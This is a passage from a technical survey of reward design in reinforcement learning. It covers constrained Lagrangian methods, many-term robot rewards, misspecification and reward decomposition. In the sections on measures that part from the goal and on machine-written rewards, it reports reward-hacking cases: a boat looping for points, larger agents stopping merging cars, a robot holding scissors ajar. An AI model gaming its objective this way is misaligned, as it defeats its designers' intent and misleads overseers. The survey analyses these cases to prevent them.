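A neural network that changes gradually has a similar problem. Let p be the probability that the robot works fast on a given shift. On average it then makes 4 + 6p deliveries and spills 8p drinks, so its score is 4 + (6 − 8λ)p. Training raises p as long as λ is below 0.75, and λ rises as long as p is above 3/8. When λ reaches 0.75, p peaks, but it is still above 3/8, so λ keeps rising and p starts to fall. When p has fallen back to 3/8, λ peaks, but it is still above 0.75, so p keeps falling. As a result, p and λ circle around the solution,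 with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the spills.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this quarter-cycle lag in simulated robots. Engineers know it from controllers that respond only to the accumulated error, and the standard multiplier is such a controller, since it adds up past violations. Stooke and colleagues added two terms that are common in industrial controllers:

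```
λ = a × (sum of past violations) + b × (current violation)
      + c × (latest change in the cost)
```

with λ still kept from going below zero. Suppose that the first term has reached 0.70 and the robot is spilling 5 drinks per shift. With the first term alone, the price is below 0.75 and the robot is still getting faster. With b at 0.1, the current excess of 2 spills adds 0.2, which brings the price to 0.90, so the robot is already slowing down. The third term reacts to a rising cost before it passes the limit, though it can also make training unstable.

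Their method reduced the oscillations and gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this method and a plain Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports better results than both earlier kinds of update, but only in simulation.

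Damping can also decide whether training finds the solution at all. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example outside reinforcement learning: minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = 0.52. Every fixed penalty on sin x instead selects one end of the range, because the trade-off curve is concave. Plain multiplier updates don't converge here either, but with enough damping the method found the right answer at all eight limits tested. The damped weight on sin x rises as soon as x goes over the limit and falls as soon as x goes under. Since training moves x in small steps, x stays near the limit instead of jumping to one end, so a changing weight can reach solutions that no fixed weight selects.

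### Limits that read as frequencies

A limit is easy to state only if the cost has a clear meaning. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study that first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs was typical. Their own costs are 1 on each step in which the agent shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average cost is therefore the share of steps with that behaviour, so a limit of 0.01 on standing in lava means the agent may stand in lava at most 1% of the time. To require a behaviour, the designer limits its absence. For example, to require the agent to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, the designer limits not looking at it to at most 10% of the time.

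They also changed how the multipliers grow. A requirement that takes the agent a long time to learn can push its multiplier so high that the updates become huge. They therefore give each constraint an adjustable number zₖ and calculate

```
λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ))
```

where a₀ belongs to the main reward, which gets whatever weight is left. With two constraints and all three numbers at zero, each weight is one third. If one constraint's number rises to 5, its weight becomes 98.7% and the main reward's falls to 0.7%. A constraint can dominate, but the weights always add up to 1.

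To test this, they gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a possible one for 2.5 million. Training stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed.

The drawback is that the main reward has almost no weight while the agent is breaking several limits. To fix this, Roy and colleagues add a *success constraint*, which requires the agent to complete the main task in a given share of episodes. In the stronger version, the main reward is weighted by the larger of its own weight and the success constraint's multiplier. This multiplier rises while the agent succeeds too rarely, so the agent keeps getting useful rewards for moving towards the goal.

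They tested the method in two video-game environments: the small Arena from their search for fixed weights, and OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air.

| Requirement | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
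| Below the minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | none |
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |
| Training steps | 10 million | up to 50 million |

In the Arena, agents given only one of the five behavioural limits learned to respect it and reach the goal within 3 million steps. Agents given all five at once respected the limits but never learned to reach the goal. With the success constraint added, they did both by the end of training, and they learned much faster with the stronger version of that constraint. In OpenWorld, the agent also reached its goals while respecting four limits. Roy and colleagues show these results as learning curves, averaged over five runs in the Arena, and don't list the exact final rates.

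One such run takes about 1% as many steps as the whole 343-run search for fixed weights, though each agent in that search trained for less time and had no success constraint.

### Who chooses the limit

Someone still has to choose the limits, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that people can check and debate a limit because it is in the same units as the result. If a company raises its limit on unsafe responses from 1% to 2%, everyone can see that it has relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

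A limit has less advantage over a weight when the quantity being limited has no natural unit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains a language model to be helpful while limiting a harm score that another model assigns. The researchers set the limit at 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which is much like choosing a weight.

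The method also has its own settings, such as the step size. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, as fixed penalties and as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes came within a percentage point of the target, but none of the penalties did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good penalty, but the step size needed less precision. Other settings can be harder to choose. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier needs an upper bound, which the researchers chose for each environment by testing eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000.

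When a limit is impossible to meet, its multiplier keeps growing, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful warning. Normalised multipliers can't grow like this, so the designer has to watch instead for a constraint that takes nearly all the weight.

A limit can also misrepresent what the designer wants. If the office would always like fewer spills, a limit of 3 gives no credit for getting from 3 to 1 and treats 3.1 as unacceptable. Ramirez and colleagues accept this objection, and recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy's later thesis, likewise concludes that no method is universal and that designers have to choose one to suit the application.

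### Averages and noise

A limit on an average allows rare disasters. A robot that spills nothing on 97 shifts and 100 drinks on each of the next three meets a limit of 3 spills per shift on average. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, the damped Lagrangian method had an average safety cost of 13.7 per episode during training, but the cost was 48 or more in 10% of episodes and 83 or more in 1%. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety allowance to the state, so the agent can become more careful as it uses the allowance up. Its average cost was 0.2, and the cost was zero even at the 99th percentile. Its task score was similar to the Lagrangian method's (2.81 compared with 2.91).

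A designer can also apply the limit in each state separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier, and adds a stabilising term to the updates. Another option is to keep the limit on an average but change the quantity being averaged. For example, the office could require that at most 1% of shifts have more than 3 spills.

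Limits on rare events are harder to enforce because the algorithm has to estimate how often the events occur from a sample. In the Arena, each multiplier update used the latest 2,000 steps. An agent exactly at the 1% lava limit would spend an average of 20 of those steps in lava, but chance alone would typically vary the count from 16 to 24, even if the steps were independent. In OpenWorld, with a limit of 0.1% and samples of 5,000 steps, the average is 5 and the typical range is 3 to 7. The multiplier therefore keeps changing even when the policy is already at the limit.

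Larger samples reduce the noise, but they include more steps from older versions of the policy. Roy and colleagues found that frequent updates from such samples made the multipliers overshoot. For very rare events, neither small nor large samples work well. If a car is allowed to crash at most once per million kilometres and drives 10,000 km between updates, about 99 updates in 100 will be based on data with no crash and will lower the multiplier, whether or not the car is safe enough.

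### Walking robots

One of the clearest recent tests on hardware is from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*. They trained a walking policy for BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall, with one limit on energy use and another on the difference between its left and right movements. They compared it with a policy trained on a fixed energy penalty and with a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the robot. On the real robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, the average motor power was

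| Method | Power (watts) |
|---|---|
| Energy limit | 1.75 |
| Fixed energy penalty | 3.91 |
| Planning controller | 9.12 |

The first two were closer in the training simulator, at 2.20 and 3.13 watts. Huang and colleagues had tried nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights did not save energy, and high ones made the robot fall.

They also had to search for the limit. They tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules per 24-second episode and chose 60, which gave the best balance between low energy use and stable walking. This search took fewer trials than the penalty search, and its results were easier to interpret. Changing the multiplier's learning rate by a factor of 100 made little difference to the final energy use.

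A method with a fixed weight did nearly as well. P3O, an existing algorithm, applies a fixed weight only to the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit. With a weight of 1 for both quantities, it met both limits and used about as much energy, though it took longer to train. The drinks robot shows why this can work. If only average spills above 3 are penalized, every weight above 1.4 gives exactly 3 spills, so the designer needs a weight that is high enough rather than exactly right. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stating the limit, whether or not the weight changes. But a third method, which also combined limits with fixed weights, broke the energy limit at a weight of 1 and made the robot fall sooner at a weight of 10.

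Earlier researchers had turned many reward terms into constraints for four-legged robots. Huang and colleagues found that adding more limits made it harder to train a humanoid. When they added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, the robot fell much sooner, and none of the methods they tested met the self-collision limit. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer safe movements available. They also think self-collisions were hard to predict because the simulator data used in training gave the joint angles and the motion of the body but not the position of each part in space.

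### Language models

GRPO's division by the group's spread can cancel out a constraint's multiplier, just as it can cancel out the weight on a length reward. If every answer in a group is correct but some break a safety rule, raising the multiplier has no effect on that group.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by dividing the reward and each cost by their own spreads before applying the multipliers. They use the same yes/no costs and normalised multipliers as Roy and colleagues, but count whole episodes instead of single steps. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, their method kept to the limits better than summing them before dividing, and performed the task as well or better. Dividing by the spreads changes the exchange rates, as it does in GDPO, and they acknowledge that the result is no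 longer exactly the original Lagrangian. This should matter less here than with fixed weights, because the multiplier keeps changing until the measured frequency meets the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* uses a simpler method without the division.

Sometimes the multiplier adapts only in a short final stage, after training with a fixed weight. The language model with the harm limit of 1.495 had already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. The adaptive stage took only 20 more steps, less than an hour. The multiplier rose at first, then fell once the harm score dropped below the limit.

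Lu and Jiang also included the Lagrangian method among the nine existing methods they compared on mathematics problems. On one of the Qwen2.5 models, its final accuracy was about 44%, compared with 36% for fixed weights. However, its accuracy had fallen by at least 10 percentage points from its peak, and its answers were three to four times as long as those from COVER, which reached 42%. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, accuracy and clarity improved together under fixed weights, and the same model reached 85% accuracy and a perfect clarity score.

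## Rewards with many terms: omissions, double counting and exploited terms

Few engineered rewards stay as short as deliveries minus spills. Designers train an agent, notice a fault in its behaviour and add a term against it, and the new term changes the trade-offs that the old weights had set. Suppose the drinks robot's spill penalty is 0.7, so the fast policy wins with a score of 4.4. People in the office complain about the noise of hard braking, which happens 10 times per shift under the fast policy, 4 times under the middle one and twice under the careful one. The designer adds a penalty of 0.1 for each hard stop:

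```
fast:     10 − 0.7 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.4
middle:    6 − 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 × 4  = 3.5
careful:   4 − 0.7 × 0 − 0.1 × 2  = 3.8
```

The careful policy now earns the higher reward, so a small noise penalty has cut deliveries by 60%. Hard stops and spills rise together, so the new term acts like a larger spill penalty. The spill penalty at which the fast and careful policies tie has fallen from 0.75 to 0.65. If the designer adds a speed bonus to recover deliveries, the balance between the two policies shifts again.

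Rewards in robotics can accumulate many terms. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 reward terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid, including one that keeps the humanoid's arms from moving too far. Once the basic controller worked, a second stage of training added penalties for joint movement during standing, to improve the transfer from simulation to real robots. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) starts with a basic reward for reaching a goal quickly and adds eight shaping terms, some of which discourage unsteady steering. These terms did not remove all the wiggles, so the researchers added two mechanisms outside the reward to remove the rest.

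### Fourteen terms for a walking robot

A reward from *CARO* (2026), a paper on four-legged walking, is typical. Two terms reward the robot for following a commanded speed and turning rate, and the other twelve concern how it moves.

| Term | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded speed | +1.0 | Ignoring the command |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | +0.5 | Drifting off course |
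| Vertical speed, squared | −2.0 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch speed, squared | −0.05 | Rocking |
| Tilt of the body, squared | −0.2 | Leaning |
| Distance from a body height of 0.36, squared | −1.0 | Crouching or standing too tall |
| Joint torque, squared | −0.00001 | Straining the motors |
| Joint acceleration, squared | −0.00000025 | Jerky joints |
| Change in the action since the last step, squared | −0.01 | Erratic commands |
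| Number of collisions | −1.0 | Knocking into things |
| Joint movement beyond the limits | −10.0 | Damaging the joints |
| Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | +1.0 | Shuffling |
| Distance of the joints from their default pose | −0.05 | Fidgeting at a standstill |
| Speed of a foot on the ground | −0.05 | Slipping |

Most of the purposes in the last column follow from the formulas. *FT-WBC* (2026) says that similar terms guard against heading drift and body oscillation, and *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) says that two others discourage shuffling and sliding feet.

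It is hard to tell from the weights alone which terms matter. Assuming standard units, a body 10 cm too low adds a penalty of 0.01 per step, at a weight of 1.0. Twelve joints that each accelerate at 100 radians per second squared together add a penalty of 0.03 per step, at a weight four million times smaller.

Nearly all the penalties also apply to movement, so each one adds to the incentive to stand still. The reward for speed is exp(−error² / σ), where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If σ is 0.25 and the command is 0.25 metres per second, a robot that doesn't move still earns 78% of the speed reward and avoids almost every penalty. At a command of 1 metre per second, it earns only 2%. An untrained robot may therefore learn to avoid the penalties before it learns to walk, much as language models learned to write short answers before correct ones.

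Designers seem to reuse many of these weights. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses the same weights as *CARO* for speed, turning, vertical speed, rocking, joint acceleration and body height, presumably because both projects started from similar code. It doubles the weight on speed for a version that runs fast on flat ground. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one system for several robots but keeps the weights previously tuned for each one.

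### Goals that nobody wrote down

A goal with no term in the reward has a weight of zero, so the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in the goals that the reward includes. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that includes progress but not passenger comfort. The best policy may then accelerate and brake violently. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine publications whose driving rewards left out comfort.

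Adding a missing term can fix an omission, but the new term may conflict with existing ones. Two of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed penalise hard braking, which makes the ride smoother but could also discourage emergency braking. There are also many possible omissions. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the outside world, which range from pedestrians to the climate. Other researchers have proposed a general penalty for changing the environment, to cover harms that nobody thought to list. Knox and colleagues warn that this penalty may have the same problems as a shaping term.

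### One outcome, two charges

Terms can also overlap. A driving reward might penalise collisions and, separately, the cost of repairing the car. Suppose the designer sets the collision penalty at 100 for a typical crash, 60 for harm to other people and 40 for damage to the car, and the repair penalty charges the same damage again:

| | Harm to others | Damage to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 60 | 40 |
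| Repair penalty | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 80 |

The designer meant harm to people to count for more than damage to the car, but the reward now does the opposite. Deleting the collision penalty would leave injuries out of the reward, and deleting the repair penalty would leave out wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repairs, then dropping the repairs part because the repair penalty already covers it.

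In the walking reward, a single stumble triggers several penalties. If the body drops at 0.5 metres per second, rolls at 2 radians per second, tilts by 30 degrees and ends up 10 cm too low, the penalties for that step are 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. If a knee also hits the ground, the collision term adds a penalty of 1. This overlap may be useful, because no single measurement detects every stumble. But the designer can't tell from any one weight how strongly the reward discourages stumbling. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) also uses 14 reward terms, including three for the timing of steps: the time the feet spend in the air, how much that time differs between feet, and how well the legs keep a set rhythm. The rhythm term has a weight of 10, twice the weight for following the commanded speed.

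### Measures that part from the goal

Many reward terms measure something that usually goes along with the goal, not the goal itself. According to *Goodhart's law*, such a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, many driving rewards measure progress by speed or distance travelled, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car can earn this reward while driving away from its destination. Rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the destination is better, but roads bend, so they recommend measuring distance along the route.

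The best-known early case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated bicycle had to both keep its balance and reach a particular place. It went round in circles because it earned a reward for heading towards the goal and received no penalty for heading away.

The repeated hints had outweighed the reward for arriving. Suppose each step towards the goal earns 1, steps away from it cost nothing, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. If the goal is 100 steps away and arriving ends the episode, then without discounting

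```
ride to the goal:    100 + reward for arriving
ride in circles:     about 500
```

because roughly half of each circle heads towards the goal. Arriving has to be worth more than 400 hints to win, and the figure grows with the length of the episode. Potential-based shaping closes this loophole.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

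Points for targets outweighed finishing because the reward gave finishing no weight of its own. The reward therefore left out a goal and relied on a stand-in measure, the game's score. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, while OpenAI says it had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Under either account, the fix is a reward for completing the course that is larger than anything the boat could earn in the lagoon in the same time.

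Researchers usually call such behaviour reward hacking. Knox and colleagues object to the term, arguing that it is unfair to blame the agent for correctly maximising a faulty reward. To test for a loophole, they suggest taking a run with bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward is probably at fault. If it has the lower return, the agent may just need more training.

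### Wrong weights, wrong measures and wrong scope

These stories involve one agent each, so they can't show when a faulty reward does harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by writing nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks and scoring the trained agents on a separate true reward. They distinguish three faults:

- *Wrong weights*: the reward contains the right goals but gets their relative importance wrong.
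- *Wrong measures*: the reward captures a goal with a different quantity, such as average speed in place of travel time.
- *Wrong scope*: the reward measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The tasks were controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting Covid restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each reward, the researchers trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and checked whether larger networks earned less of the true reward.

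| Task | Fault in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces travel time | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid | Health penalty too small | Weights | No |
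| Covid | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes, gradually |

Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights did harm in this test, compared with four of the other five. This suggests that designers should worry about what they measure before fine-tuning the weights. But nine hand-built cases can't establish a general rate, and the result must depend on how wrong the weights are. The Riverraid reward with the wrong weights also became harmful in another test, where the true reward rose and then fell with longer training.

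The sudden drops came from changes in strategy. In one traffic task, cars from a side road had to merge onto a highway, and the agent controlled some of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars before the merge. Suppose 20 highway cars and one merging car all travel at 25 metres per second. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 28, the average speed rises from 25 to 26.7, but the stopped car never reaches its destination. This problem was not visible in the smaller networks' results, because under their strategy average speed and travel time improved together.

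In the Covid task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure under the true reward because strict rules without visible illness could cause unrest. The insulin case is similarly debatable. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. Insulin costs $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit costs $1,350, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. By this measure, their treatment cost more than it saved. A patient who can afford the insulin might still prefer it, so whether the reward was faulty depends on whose preferences count.

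Pan and colleagues found that the written reward correlated strongly with the true one in most cases, including some in which agents exploited it, so a high correlation gave little protection against exploitation. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. One detector separated good policies from bad ones 89% of the time on one traffic task but only 45% of the time on the Covid task, where guessing would give 50%.

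### How often machine-written rewards fail

Language models now write many rewards, and they make some of the same mistakes. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures among rewards from two systems, Eureka and the Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process (URDP), on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands. Both systems used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Share of rewards | Eureka | URDP |
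|---|---|---|
| Reward and success both stayed near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Agent earned a high reward but failed the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards therefore failed in one of these ways. In a task that required opening a pair of scissors, the language model added a reward for the scissors being open, so the agent held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward. In another task, two hands had to lift a pot, and the model rewarded the pot's upward speed. That speed changed so erratically while the hands were touching the pot that the agent learned nothing.

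Eureka keeps only the reward whose policy does best at the task, so it should normally reject one that leads to cheating. These figures therefore don't mean that one in ten finished robots cheats. Rejected rewards still waste training, which took about an hour on eight graphics processors for each round of revision in this study. Selection offers less protection when the measure of success is faulty, as with the flailing humanoids in the BIRD benchmark.

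Yang and colleagues try to remove bad terms before training. They first trained policies on 14 of the tasks under many random weightings and used the results to estimate which terms affect success. They then required the language model to give the other terms a weight of zero. On the six remaining tasks, the average success rate was 0.85 without any revision. When the language model selected terms from the task description alone, the rate fell to 0.09, which suggests that how relevant a term sounds is a poor guide to whether it helps.

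They also applied the rewards to recordings of a real robot under human control, with 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks. Rewards written with the estimates scored a success above a failure in 96.5% of pairs on average, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without them. This shows that the rewards can distinguish successes from failures, but not whether an agent trained on them could find a loophole, because the people controlling the robot weren't looking for one.

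### Why many-term rewards still produce working robots

These warnings may not match the experience of engineers who build walking robots. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a running humanoid, observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on direct shaping terms with no guarantee of preserving the best policy. The long lists of terms described above come from research that used robots in the real world.

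Judging whether a policy works depends on tests that don't use the reward. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* measures how closely a real robot follows the commanded speed and how it responds to pushes. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* compares predicted scores with measurements on a real robot, and shows the robot keeping its balance under sideways pushes of 80 to 100 newtons. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* varies the simulated conditions widely during training, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on a quirk of one simulator.

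Walking also suits this kind of repair because the designer can see a robot shuffle, rock or fall within seconds, then add a term and train again. The stopped cars in the traffic task would be just as easy to see, but someone who looked only at average speed would think the policy had improved. Political damage or slow wear on a motor may not show up in a short test.

Trial and error therefore tends to remove the obvious loopholes and leave the subtle ones. All eight driving teams that told Knox and colleagues about their design process had tuned their rewards this way, and none of the published rewards in the survey led to a blatant failure like the boat's. But in one racing project, the reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track, so it missed the fastest line through the bends.

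Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward when a designer is tuning separate shaping terms, or has learned something new about what the task requires from watching the agent. They are warier of changes that only make one algorithm perform better. They also suspect that designers train the final policy for longer than the versions they tested while tuning. In the Riverraid experiment, longer training made a harmless reward harmful, so the final policy needs its own tests even if every earlier version passed.

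## Separate value estimates for each goal: explanation, choice and a market-making test

Suppose the drinks robot must choose between a fast route and a slow one for the rest of its shift, and each spill costs 0.5. On average, the fast route leads to 5 deliveries and 3 spills, and the slow one to 3 deliveries and 0.2 spills. An agent that learns only totals stores a score of 3.5 for the fast route and 2.9 for the slow one. It takes the fast route because of the difference of 0.6, but nobody can tell from that figure what the choice costs. Keeping the goals apart makes this visible:

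| | Deliveries | Spills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 5.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Slow route | 3.0 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| Difference | +2.0 | −1.4 | +0.6 |

By taking the fast route, the robot gains 2 points from deliveries and loses 1.4 to extra spills. The same net gain of 0.6 could have come from a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 0.1, a trade-off the office would have much less reason to dispute. The separate figures also show how much the choice depends on the penalty for a spill. The fast route makes 2 more deliveries and causes 2.8 more spills, so the routes tie when the penalty is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71 points per spill. An office manager who thinks a spill is as bad as a missed delivery would choose the slow route.

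Agents can learn such figures directly. In *reward decomposition*, the agent receives one reward per goal and learns one *action value* per goal, which is the expected return on that goal if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent adds these values and picks the action with the highest sum. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the agent still maximises the ordinary total reward.

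Earlier researchers had split rewards mainly to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split them to explain an agent's choices. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to algorithms that train a policy network alongside the value estimates, and uses the separate estimates to help designers see why training went wrong.

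### Every estimate has to value the same policy

The separate values add up to the true total only if they all assume the same future behaviour. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state. It then moves its estimate for the action towards

```
r + γ × (estimated value of the next action a′ in the new state)
```

With one goal, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value. With several goals, the best action for deliveries may not be the best one for avoiding spills. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a′. Suppose the robot is about to reach the point where the two routes divide. Leaving out discounting, the three methods value that point as follows:

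| Next action used in the update | Deliveries | Spills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the total | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Best for each goal separately | 5 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Whatever the agent does while exploring | 4.9 | −1.43 | 3.47 |

(The last row assumes that the robot picks a route at random a tenth of the time, so it takes the slow one on 5% of occasions.)

The total of 4.9 is impossible because no route gives 5 deliveries with only 0.2 spills. The delivery estimate is for the fast route, and the spill estimate is for the slow one. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), updates its estimates this way. It had done well in two domains, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that its estimates are generally too high and that its policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training.

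They demonstrated the problem in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 and a treasure worth 15. In the square just below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have earned 15 points but ended the episode, leaving no chance of gold. After a step into the wall, one of the agent's separate estimates still included the treasure and the other included a trip to the gold. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the treasure by one step reduced its value by only 0.15, so even a small expected reward from the gold gave waiting a higher total, and the same was true on the next step.

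The method in the first row, decomposed reward Q-learning, avoids this. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when estimates are stored in a table, each goal's estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. A neural-network version also found the best policy in CliffWorld, and its estimates were very close to the true values, which could be calculated exactly because the grid is small. In Lunar Lander, with the reward split into eight parts, it learned to land safely while HRA's policy kept getting worse.

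The method in the last row, which estimates the value of the exploring policy, also did well on both tasks. However, designers usually switch off the random actions after training, so the estimates then describe a policy the agent no longer follows.

### From many terms to a few reasons

A full chart of differences is hard to read if the reward has 14 terms, like the walking robot's. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to what they call a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose the drinks robot's reward had three more terms, and the fast route compared with the slow one like this:

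```
deliveries   +2.0        spills       −1.4
punctuality  +0.3        hard stops   −0.2
                         battery use  −0.1
```

The losses add up to 1.7. The method adds gains, largest first, until they outweigh all the losses, and here deliveries alone are enough. It then adds losses, largest first, until it has enough to show that every chosen gain is needed. With only one gain chosen, one loss is enough. The explanation then needs only two of the five terms, the gain from more deliveries and the loss from more spills. When there are many gains and losses of similar size, the short version may be as long as the full chart.

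### What people learn from the charts

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such charts on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack at each of 14 decisions. One group saw bars for six types of reward, one saw maps of what the agent's estimates depended on most, one saw both and one saw neither. The participants then described how the agent made its decisions. Taken together, the two groups that saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions than the two that didn't. But only the group that saw both displays did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

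Predicting the agent's choices was harder. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next and did not improve with practice. On three decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to too much information. On some decisions where the agent's choice went against intuition, no group beat random guessing.

The bars also exposed a flaw in the estimates. The agent predicted heavy losses from damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned the values of its exploring policy, which sometimes attacked friendly units at random, whereas the finished agent seemed to attack them only when it had no other option. Only eight participants noticed the mismatch, and all of them had seen the bars.

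In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged which of an agent's rewards had higher priority, in Pacman and in a highway driving game. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both games. Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour gave no further improvement overall, though it seemed to help in the driving game when two rewards had almost equal priority.

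These charts are useful only to people who can interpret rewards, and there is some evidence that most people can. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise could write and interpret rewards about as well as goals, although they strongly preferred working with goals.

Decomposition explains the reward the designer wrote, which may not be what the designer wanted. If the penalty for a spill should have been 1, the chart still shows a loss of 1.4 and makes the fast route look sensible. A goal with no term in the reward has no bar, so if the robot startles people as it speeds round corners, the chart won't show it. A designer who knew the aim of the boat race could have seen from such a chart that the agent's expected points all came from targets and none from finishing, but someone who knew only the score would have seen nothing odd.

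The charts are more useful for telling a bad weight from a bad prediction. The owner of the household robot that broke a vase wanted to know which was the cause. If the robot expected no damage, its estimates were wrong. If it expected the damage and went ahead, the reward penalized breaking the vase too little. Even then, the owner has to work out what to change. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that these explanations may help laypeople understand an agent's objectives, but people need further explanation before they can act on them.

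### Choosing after training

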